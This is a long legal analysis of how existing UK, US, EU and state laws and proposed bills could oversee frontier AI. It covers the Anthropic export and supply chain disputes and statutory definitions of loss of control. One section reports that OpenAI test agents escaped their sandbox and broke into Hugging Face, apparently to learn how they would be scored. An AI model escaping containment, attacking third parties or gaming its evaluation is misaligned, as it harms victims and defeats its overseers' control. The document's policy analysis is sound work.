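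There is a reasonable case for leaving AI to existing regulators. A medicines regulator knows more about faulty diagnostic software than a new AI agency would, and much existing law applies whatever the technology. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded companies that consumer law applied fully to such products, and Meta made its terms fairer, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, acknowledged that AI raised complex privacy problems but did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

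General-purpose models fit this arrangement badly. A model still in training has no patients, borrowers or viewers, so it belongs to no particular regulator's sector. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 British regulators with remits relating to AI. In February 2026, three of them told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that they could act when someone deployed or used an AI system but could not approve it beforehand. The three were the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

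By February 2024 the Conservatives had partly conceded the problem, accepting that the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules at some point. Labour's manifesto that year promised such rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no government bill followed. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said the government had described the planned bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

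The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 might cover more than the regulators' evidence suggests. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing the public to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors can order a stop to any activity they think carries a risk of serious personal injury. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over cooling towers that might have spread legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors had to prove a possibility of danger, but not that any bacteria had reached the street.

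The purpose of the Health and Safety at Work Act seems to fit AI development, because training a model is work and an escaped model could injure people outside the company. Evidence of risk would be harder to supply than it was for Legionella, which was already known to kill people. The House of Lords said in 2008 that the Act was concerned with material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones, and a developer would argue that nobody had shown a material risk from its model. A prosecution under the Act failed even after smallpox escaped in Birmingham in 1978. The Act would also do little about a model trained in California. No court appears to have considered whether section 3 covers loss of control over AI, and the Health and Safety Executive would need expertise in AI to test the question.

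In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and to place responsibility on whoever was best able to prevent harm, which would often be the developer. Its concerns were mainly discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, though according to Mondaq its proposed bans also covered the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, claimed that no country had an approach fit for purpose. That would include the members of the European Union, whose AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

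A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop unsafe development. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company set its own threshold and judged its own compliance. The government's AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' cooperation. The committee wanted a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and block releases.

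The select committee also wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, while the institute supplied evidence and the regulator enforced the ministers' decisions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers already have a similar role in mergers under the Enterprise Act. But Parliament gave the merger authorities their powers in 2002, whereas an AI regulator would need a new statute before ministers could tell it which risks to control.

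The UK government missed the two-month deadline for answering the Joint Committee. The Society for Computers & Law reported that the response did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute, and promised only to keep the existing framework under review.

Around the beginning of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. None of the statutes under which British regulators were working described the danger as directly. Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, proposed an international agreement through the G20, and asked AI companies to be open about risks and work with the institute. No British regulator had a clear power to compel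 a company that refused.

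## Frontier AI under existing United States statutes

No federal statute requires a license to train or release an AI model, so federal agencies have no general power to stop an AI developer. Yet in 2026 the federal government twice took compulsory action against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, under statutes on exports and government purchasing. Lawyers had already argued for several years about how far such statutes reach.

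The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey, considered whether the government could use existing statutes to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. This would be the most ambitious use of those statutes, and the survey concluded that they don't allow it. It also covered every power that might support part of such a system, including some unlikely ones. Under section 606(c) of the Communications Act, for example, a president who has declared a national emergency may shut down any device that emits radio waves within a very wide range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Most of the computers in a data center might qualify, but the institute thought it unclear whether courts would agree.

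The institute had more confidence in conditions on federal contracts. Courts usually let a president set conditions that have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, and the institute expected a safety condition to pass that test. But three appeals courts had already read the president's power more narrowly when they blocked a COVID-19 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees. A developer could also avoid the conditions by declining federal money, just as privately funded laboratories could ignore the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA.

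The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, and the legal group Governing for Impact made a more modest case in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024). The report urged agencies to apply the laws they already enforced, in areas such as employment, housing, education and finance, to harmful uses of AI. This works well for harms an agency already handles. A housing regulator can act against discriminatory tenant-screening software without a general theory of AI, but neither it nor the other agencies could refuse permission for a training run.

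The Defense Production Act came closest to supporting a duty aimed at frontier developers. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the president influence private industry in the interests of "national defense", and has since redefined that phrase to cover many other emergencies. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their safety tests and the security of their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. He appears to have relied mainly on section 705, which lets the government collect information from companies.

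Critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction. The institute found that argument weak but conceded that the reporting duty was unusual, because the new reports had no end date and the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-time industry surveys. Its last survey of AI was in 1994. The reports would have given the government early warning of a dangerous model but no power to stop it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

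### The Commerce Department's letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to two of its advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. It said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls. Anthropic considered these weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce withdrew the letter on 30 June.

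The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify one company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Just Security called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national and to models that no export rule had restricted.

Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports for military intelligence in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It seems unlikely to cover a Canadian accountant, for example. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models enabled.

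The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a better fit. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One example it gives is informing a person that an export needs a license. But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through the interagency process in the preceding subsection, which includes public comment. A private letter can impose the control, but it does not replace that process.

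Both provisions also require an export. Sending a model's weights to a server in Germany would clearly qualify. Commerce's regulations also treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A person who uses Fable 5 receives answers to their questions, but not the weights, the source code or the design.

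Commerce's rules make it difficult to call that a release. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from its definition of a deemed export, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

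Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. A court might accept that a foreign company had obtained the technology after asking millions of carefully chosen questions. It would have to go much further to treat one tourist's question about restaurants as a release on the ground that a million other questions might together amount to one.

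The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, under which a model's individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, but Commerce had imposed its license requirement on the models, not on individual answers. Commerce could also have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

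The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that access to a model over the internet was not a release, and that the models and their answers might be "informational materials", which a different statute protects from economic sanctions. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later. Judges usually dismiss a case as moot once the restriction is gone, and the suit appears to have produced no ruling on the export question.

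A challenger would have faced a second obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. In the 2025 case about storing used nuclear fuel, the Supreme Court said that this last argument rarely succeeds and compared it to a Hail Mary pass. An agency may therefore be able to keep acting on a doubtful reading of its powers because no one can get a court to reject it.

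The letter's restrictions were also a poor fit for the stated danger. If someone could bypass the models' safety controls, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not restrict Americans. Commerce had authority over foreigners' access to technology, so it described a general safety problem as a problem of foreigners' access. Anthropic withdrew the models entirely, which made the order look broader than it was.

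### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department's contract for Claude prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

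On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, warning that he would otherwise either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department then issued formal designations under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

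The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a 2010 law that Congress passed in response to fears about malicious code and counterfeit parts in military systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on it or degrade it. In its four-page memorandum, the department argued that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they gave the company "an operational veto".

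Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). She read the definition as covering secret tampering, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking difficult questions or insisting on a contract term. Otherwise, the Secretary could exclude any company he found arrogant, and the limits Congress had put on his power would have no effect.

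The department then argued that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely, perhaps through a "poisoned" update. It asked Lin to be "most deferential" because predicting supply chain risks was within its expertise. She agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that "even according maximum deference" the department had given no concrete reason to expect covert sabotage. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after the department had installed it, and the department and its contractors tested each new model before using it. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

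Lin also found that the department had skipped the statute's safeguards. The statute required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but he stated the conclusion without explanation. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company about the contract, writing "we are very close here".

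Lin set the designation aside as contrary to the statute and unsupported by the evidence. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors doing other business with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over lawful military uses.

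The government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. That argument succeeded. The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. 4713. The Act's definition covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" it.

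On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Katsas thought Anthropic manipulated Claude, in the plain sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The statute did not require a bad motive, and its definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, since the words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility more clearly.

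Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, in light of the words before it. The Supreme Court read "other measures" in the public health statute in much the same way when it rejected the eviction ban. Katsas's one good textual reply is that "extract data" also appears in the list and does not imply malice. But his reading covers a great deal of normal business. The National Law Review pointed out that the department could exclude a software company for cutting off customers who do not pay or for sending out updates.

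The judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for military work, and that the department had identified no supply chain risk before the dispute. Katsas thought the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defense system might therefore "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He accepted the Secretary's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. He also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin had found that the department was retaliating for the company's public criticism.

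His court had shown caution in April, when it declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military purchasing during an active conflict. Such deference concerns how dangerous something is and what to do about it, so it does not explain the different results on what the statutes mean. Those came mainly from the words "adversary" and "subvert" in one statute and "any person" and "manipulate" in the other.

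Neither case is fully over. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) noted that the government had appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. The press does not appear to have reported an appeal from her August ruling. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A think tank aligned with Trump also opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

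If Katsas's reading stands, the department could probably also exclude a developer that had accidentally trained a model to resist instructions, because motive would not matter. But exclusion would only keep the model out of the department's systems and its contractors' military work, and the developer could continue training it and selling it to everyone else.

### Emergency powers after the tariff case

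A president who wants to go beyond purchasing might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. After declaring an emergency over a largely foreign threat, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act for a plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and businesses including two educational toy companies sued.

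In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. A majority joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that interpreted the text. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute. Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. The neighboring verbs, such as "investigate", "nullify" and "prohibit", do not concern raising revenue.

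Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. In that part, Roberts noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half-century, and he rejected exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs. But he focused on tariffs, a power that belongs to Congress in peacetime, and left some doubt about other powers over foreign relations. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs because Congress usually gives presidents wide discretion there.

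Three justices therefore applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute, three would have exempted such statutes, and three did not rely on it. A government lawyer defending an AI order on security grounds could not confidently predict whether the clear-authorization requirement of *West Virginia v. EPA* would apply. The lawyer could more safely assume that all nine justices would start with the statute's verbs.

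On that point, an AI order might be easier to defend than the tariffs, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prohibit" transactions. A ban on selling frontier AI services to a hostile government would be a conventional use of the Act. But the Act excludes "informational materials", and lawyers disagree about whether that exclusion covers a model's weights or its answers. The Act also gives the president no authority over an American company that runs a dangerous model on its own computers, if no foreigner has an interest in the transaction.

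### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested the gap in practice. While OpenAI was testing its models for hacking ability, agents built on them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, over three days. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. It later chose to pause some of its training for two weeks.

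Export controls would have been little help to a federal agency that wanted, on 21 July, to order OpenAI to stop running such agents until it could show that the isolation worked. OpenAI was running the test for itself, and an American company exports nothing when it runs its own model in the United States. The Commerce Department might have required a license before foreign employees could handle the weights, but American employees could have kept running the agents. If the agents had copied the weights to a server abroad, that might have counted as an export, but requiring a license would not have brought the copy back.

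The purpose of the Defense Production Act is more promising, because its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and official guidance lists cyberattacks among the emergencies the Act covers. Its powers are less suitable. The president may require a company to put government contracts ahead of its other work, and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order the others to prioritize safer work.

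An official could have tried this by ordering OpenAI to put an urgent government security contract ahead of its other work. That would have taken up some of its staff and computers without prohibiting the test. An allocation order could have diverted chips, but the Act restricts allocations in the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to national defense. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic was closer to the Act's usual purpose, because he wanted to make a company supply something.

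*Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) would also have worried the government's lawyers. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute authorized the seizure, although the Defense Production Act was already in force. A president who stopped a private company's research would need to identify the clause that allowed it, and the power to order a company to produce or share something does not obviously include the power to order it to stop.

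The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the strongest of the three arguments. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase about as general as "the public interest". Congress narrowed the meaning of "unfair" in 1994. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress also barred the FTC from using public policy as its main reason for calling a practice unfair.

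Hugging Face's users could not have avoided an attack they knew nothing about, and the FTC has often treated small businesses as consumers. For the balancing step, if each further week of testing carried a 2 percent chance of another break-in costing $200 million, the expected injury would be $4 million a week, eight times the cost of proper isolation if that cost $500,000 a week. The FTC would need evidence for those figures, but it would not have to prove that another attack was certain.

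The FTC also had a useful precedent in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which the Third Circuit let it sue a hotel company over poor security after hackers had broken in three times and stolen data on more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham objected that criminals had caused the harm, but the court answered that a company can still be responsible for harm it could have foreseen. That objection would have been weaker coming from OpenAI, since the intruders were its own agents.

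Getting an order quickly is harder. To stop a company, the FTC must either hold its own hearing, which may take a year or more, or ask a federal judge for a temporary injunction under section 13(b). For an injunction, it must have reason to believe that the company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the Third Circuit held in 2019 that a past violation is not enough. Once OpenAI had contained the agents, its lawyers would have said that the danger was over. The FTC would then have needed to show that the company was likely to run similar tests with the same weakness.

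The order would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program, because a judge could not tell what would violate it. An order not to train "unsafe models" would have the same problem, but an order not to run agents with hacking tools on a network connected to the internet would probably be clear enough.

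An injunction against one kind of test therefore seems possible, but a halt to training frontier models looks unlikely. A court would ask whether a 1938 consumer protection law allowed the FTC to stop a company's main business because of dangers to the whole country, and several justices would want clear authorization from Congress. Mass casualties would certainly injure consumers, but the size of the injury doesn't give the FTC licensing power. The Institute for Law & AI reported a common view that section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for threats to national security.

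Hugging Face itself might have moved faster by suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets the victim of a break-in seek an injunction. But the Act requires intentional access, so a judge would have had to decide whether OpenAI intended what its agents did. A lawsuit would also have protected only Hugging Face.

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand confidential information from companies without accusing them of anything, so opening an inquiry can be much easier than getting an injunction. The inquiry could give the FTC the evidence about risks and precautions that an unfairness case would need, but the companies can keep training models in the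 meantime.

The White House relied on persuasion. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The FCC's inquiry into state AI laws did not create enforceable obligations either, and an express power to order a halt would require new legislation, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

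Existing statutes could still give voluntary promises some legal force. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits for actions they take under an agreement that the president has approved to help national defense. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that laboratories could use this provision to agree on safety standards, or even on a pause in large training runs. An accord signed at the White House does not get that protection unless it also follows section 708's procedures.

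The FTC could also act if a company told its customers that an outside auditor checked its models and then denied the auditor access to them. A false claim that matters to customers can be deceptive under section 5, and the FTC has enforced companies' privacy promises on that basis since the 1990s. A company could avoid this liability by promising less. If it announced that it would run its agents without outside checks, the FTC would have to prove that the practice was unfair rather than deceptive.

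## Laws and bills that name catastrophic risk or loss of control

None of the statutes that a federal agency could have tried to use against OpenAI in July 2026 mentions an AI system escaping its developer. By then the European Union and several American states had laws written with that danger in mind, and members of Congress were proposing more. The definitions in these laws and bills differ so much that the same accident could get a model shut down under one text and not require a report under another.

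### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The article sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it doesn't mention control.

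Recital 110, one of 180 explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk that models will copy themselves or train other models. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. A recital can still help a judge choose between two possible readings of an article. Article 3(65) is broad enough to cover loss of control, so recital 110 is good evidence that it does.

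A third text, a code of practice that independent experts drafted, goes into more detail. The Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies choose whether to sign, and Meta refused.

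A company can break the code without breaching the Act, because the Commission would still have to show that it had violated Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But Article 55 lets signatories rely on the code to show that they comply, and non-signatories must show that they have another adequate method. A developer that ignored loss of control would therefore have difficulty showing that it complied, whether or not it had signed. The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU by a formal act.

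Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to reduce a risk if the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge the Commission in the EU courts.

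These powers are weakest before a model's release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, yet Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's "development". The two articles are compatible if this duty applies only to models already on the market. On that reading, the Commission could not stop a company from training an unreleased model.

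### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophic risk, in the text Counsel Stack reproduces, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

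Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can order a model stopped. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

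New York also dropped its strictest provision. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in return for amendments that removed the prohibition and replaced most of the definitions with California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but cannot halt a model.

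The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, explains a federal bill that would override parts of all three laws, which it describes as "closely related". In July, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, complained that no law guaranteed that companies could shut down a system that "slips out of human control", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If he was right, no state had filled the gap that Newsom's veto left.

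### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft used California's casualty figure of more than 50 people and would have required audits and incident reports. Its three-year freeze on state AI laws attracted the most attention. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

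On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does, including the clause on a model evading control, but also covers a model helping with cyber weapons. Its list of reportable incidents is broader. "Loss of control of such model" is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

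Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce a power that the June draft lacked, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". On a preliminary determination, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the company beforehand if there was no time. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after a new finding each time. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for ten years.

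A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, unless it claimed that the power itself was unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The company could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks of work to a false alarm before any judge considered the evidence.

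The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the catastrophe may be some way off. Suppose the Secretary thought that a model had a 3 percent chance of helping someone cause an epidemic within two years. The government could argue that this risk is already present. The company would reply that nearly every serious risk exists before any harm occurs, so "imminent" would add nothing on the government's reading. A court would probably prefer the company's reading, but the drafters could have avoided the question by specifying how soon the harm must be expected.

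Reactions were warmer than in June. Nat Purser of AVERI called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement that Capitol Releases published. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by an advocate who planned to send the sponsors corrections, welcomed the emergency power but found several weaknesses in the bill. Only independent evaluators would have a duty to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, and the bill requires evaluators only for the largest developers, roughly five companies. The Commerce Department could not subpoena documents to investigate an incident. The bill also left out the June draft's whistleblower protections and did not define "loss of control".

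Section 9 would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The commentary pointed out that this ban does not depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal reporting rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, states still could not enforce their own. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would preserve stronger state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

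### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

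A covered incident includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes three events that need not cause any harm: sabotaging a shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. But the Secretary could not act on a forecast, because an incident must already have happened.

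The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Refusing to obey could cost the company $20 million a day. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would let officials subpoena witnesses and documents.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible for laboratory tests, where developers should be free to provoke bad behavior. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face, less than two weeks before Lieu introduced the bill, were taking part in a test. Homeland Security could argue that an agent is outside the test once it leaves the controlled environment. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as testing in such an environment, but it does not define "other structured testing", so the company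 could reply that the exclusion still applies.

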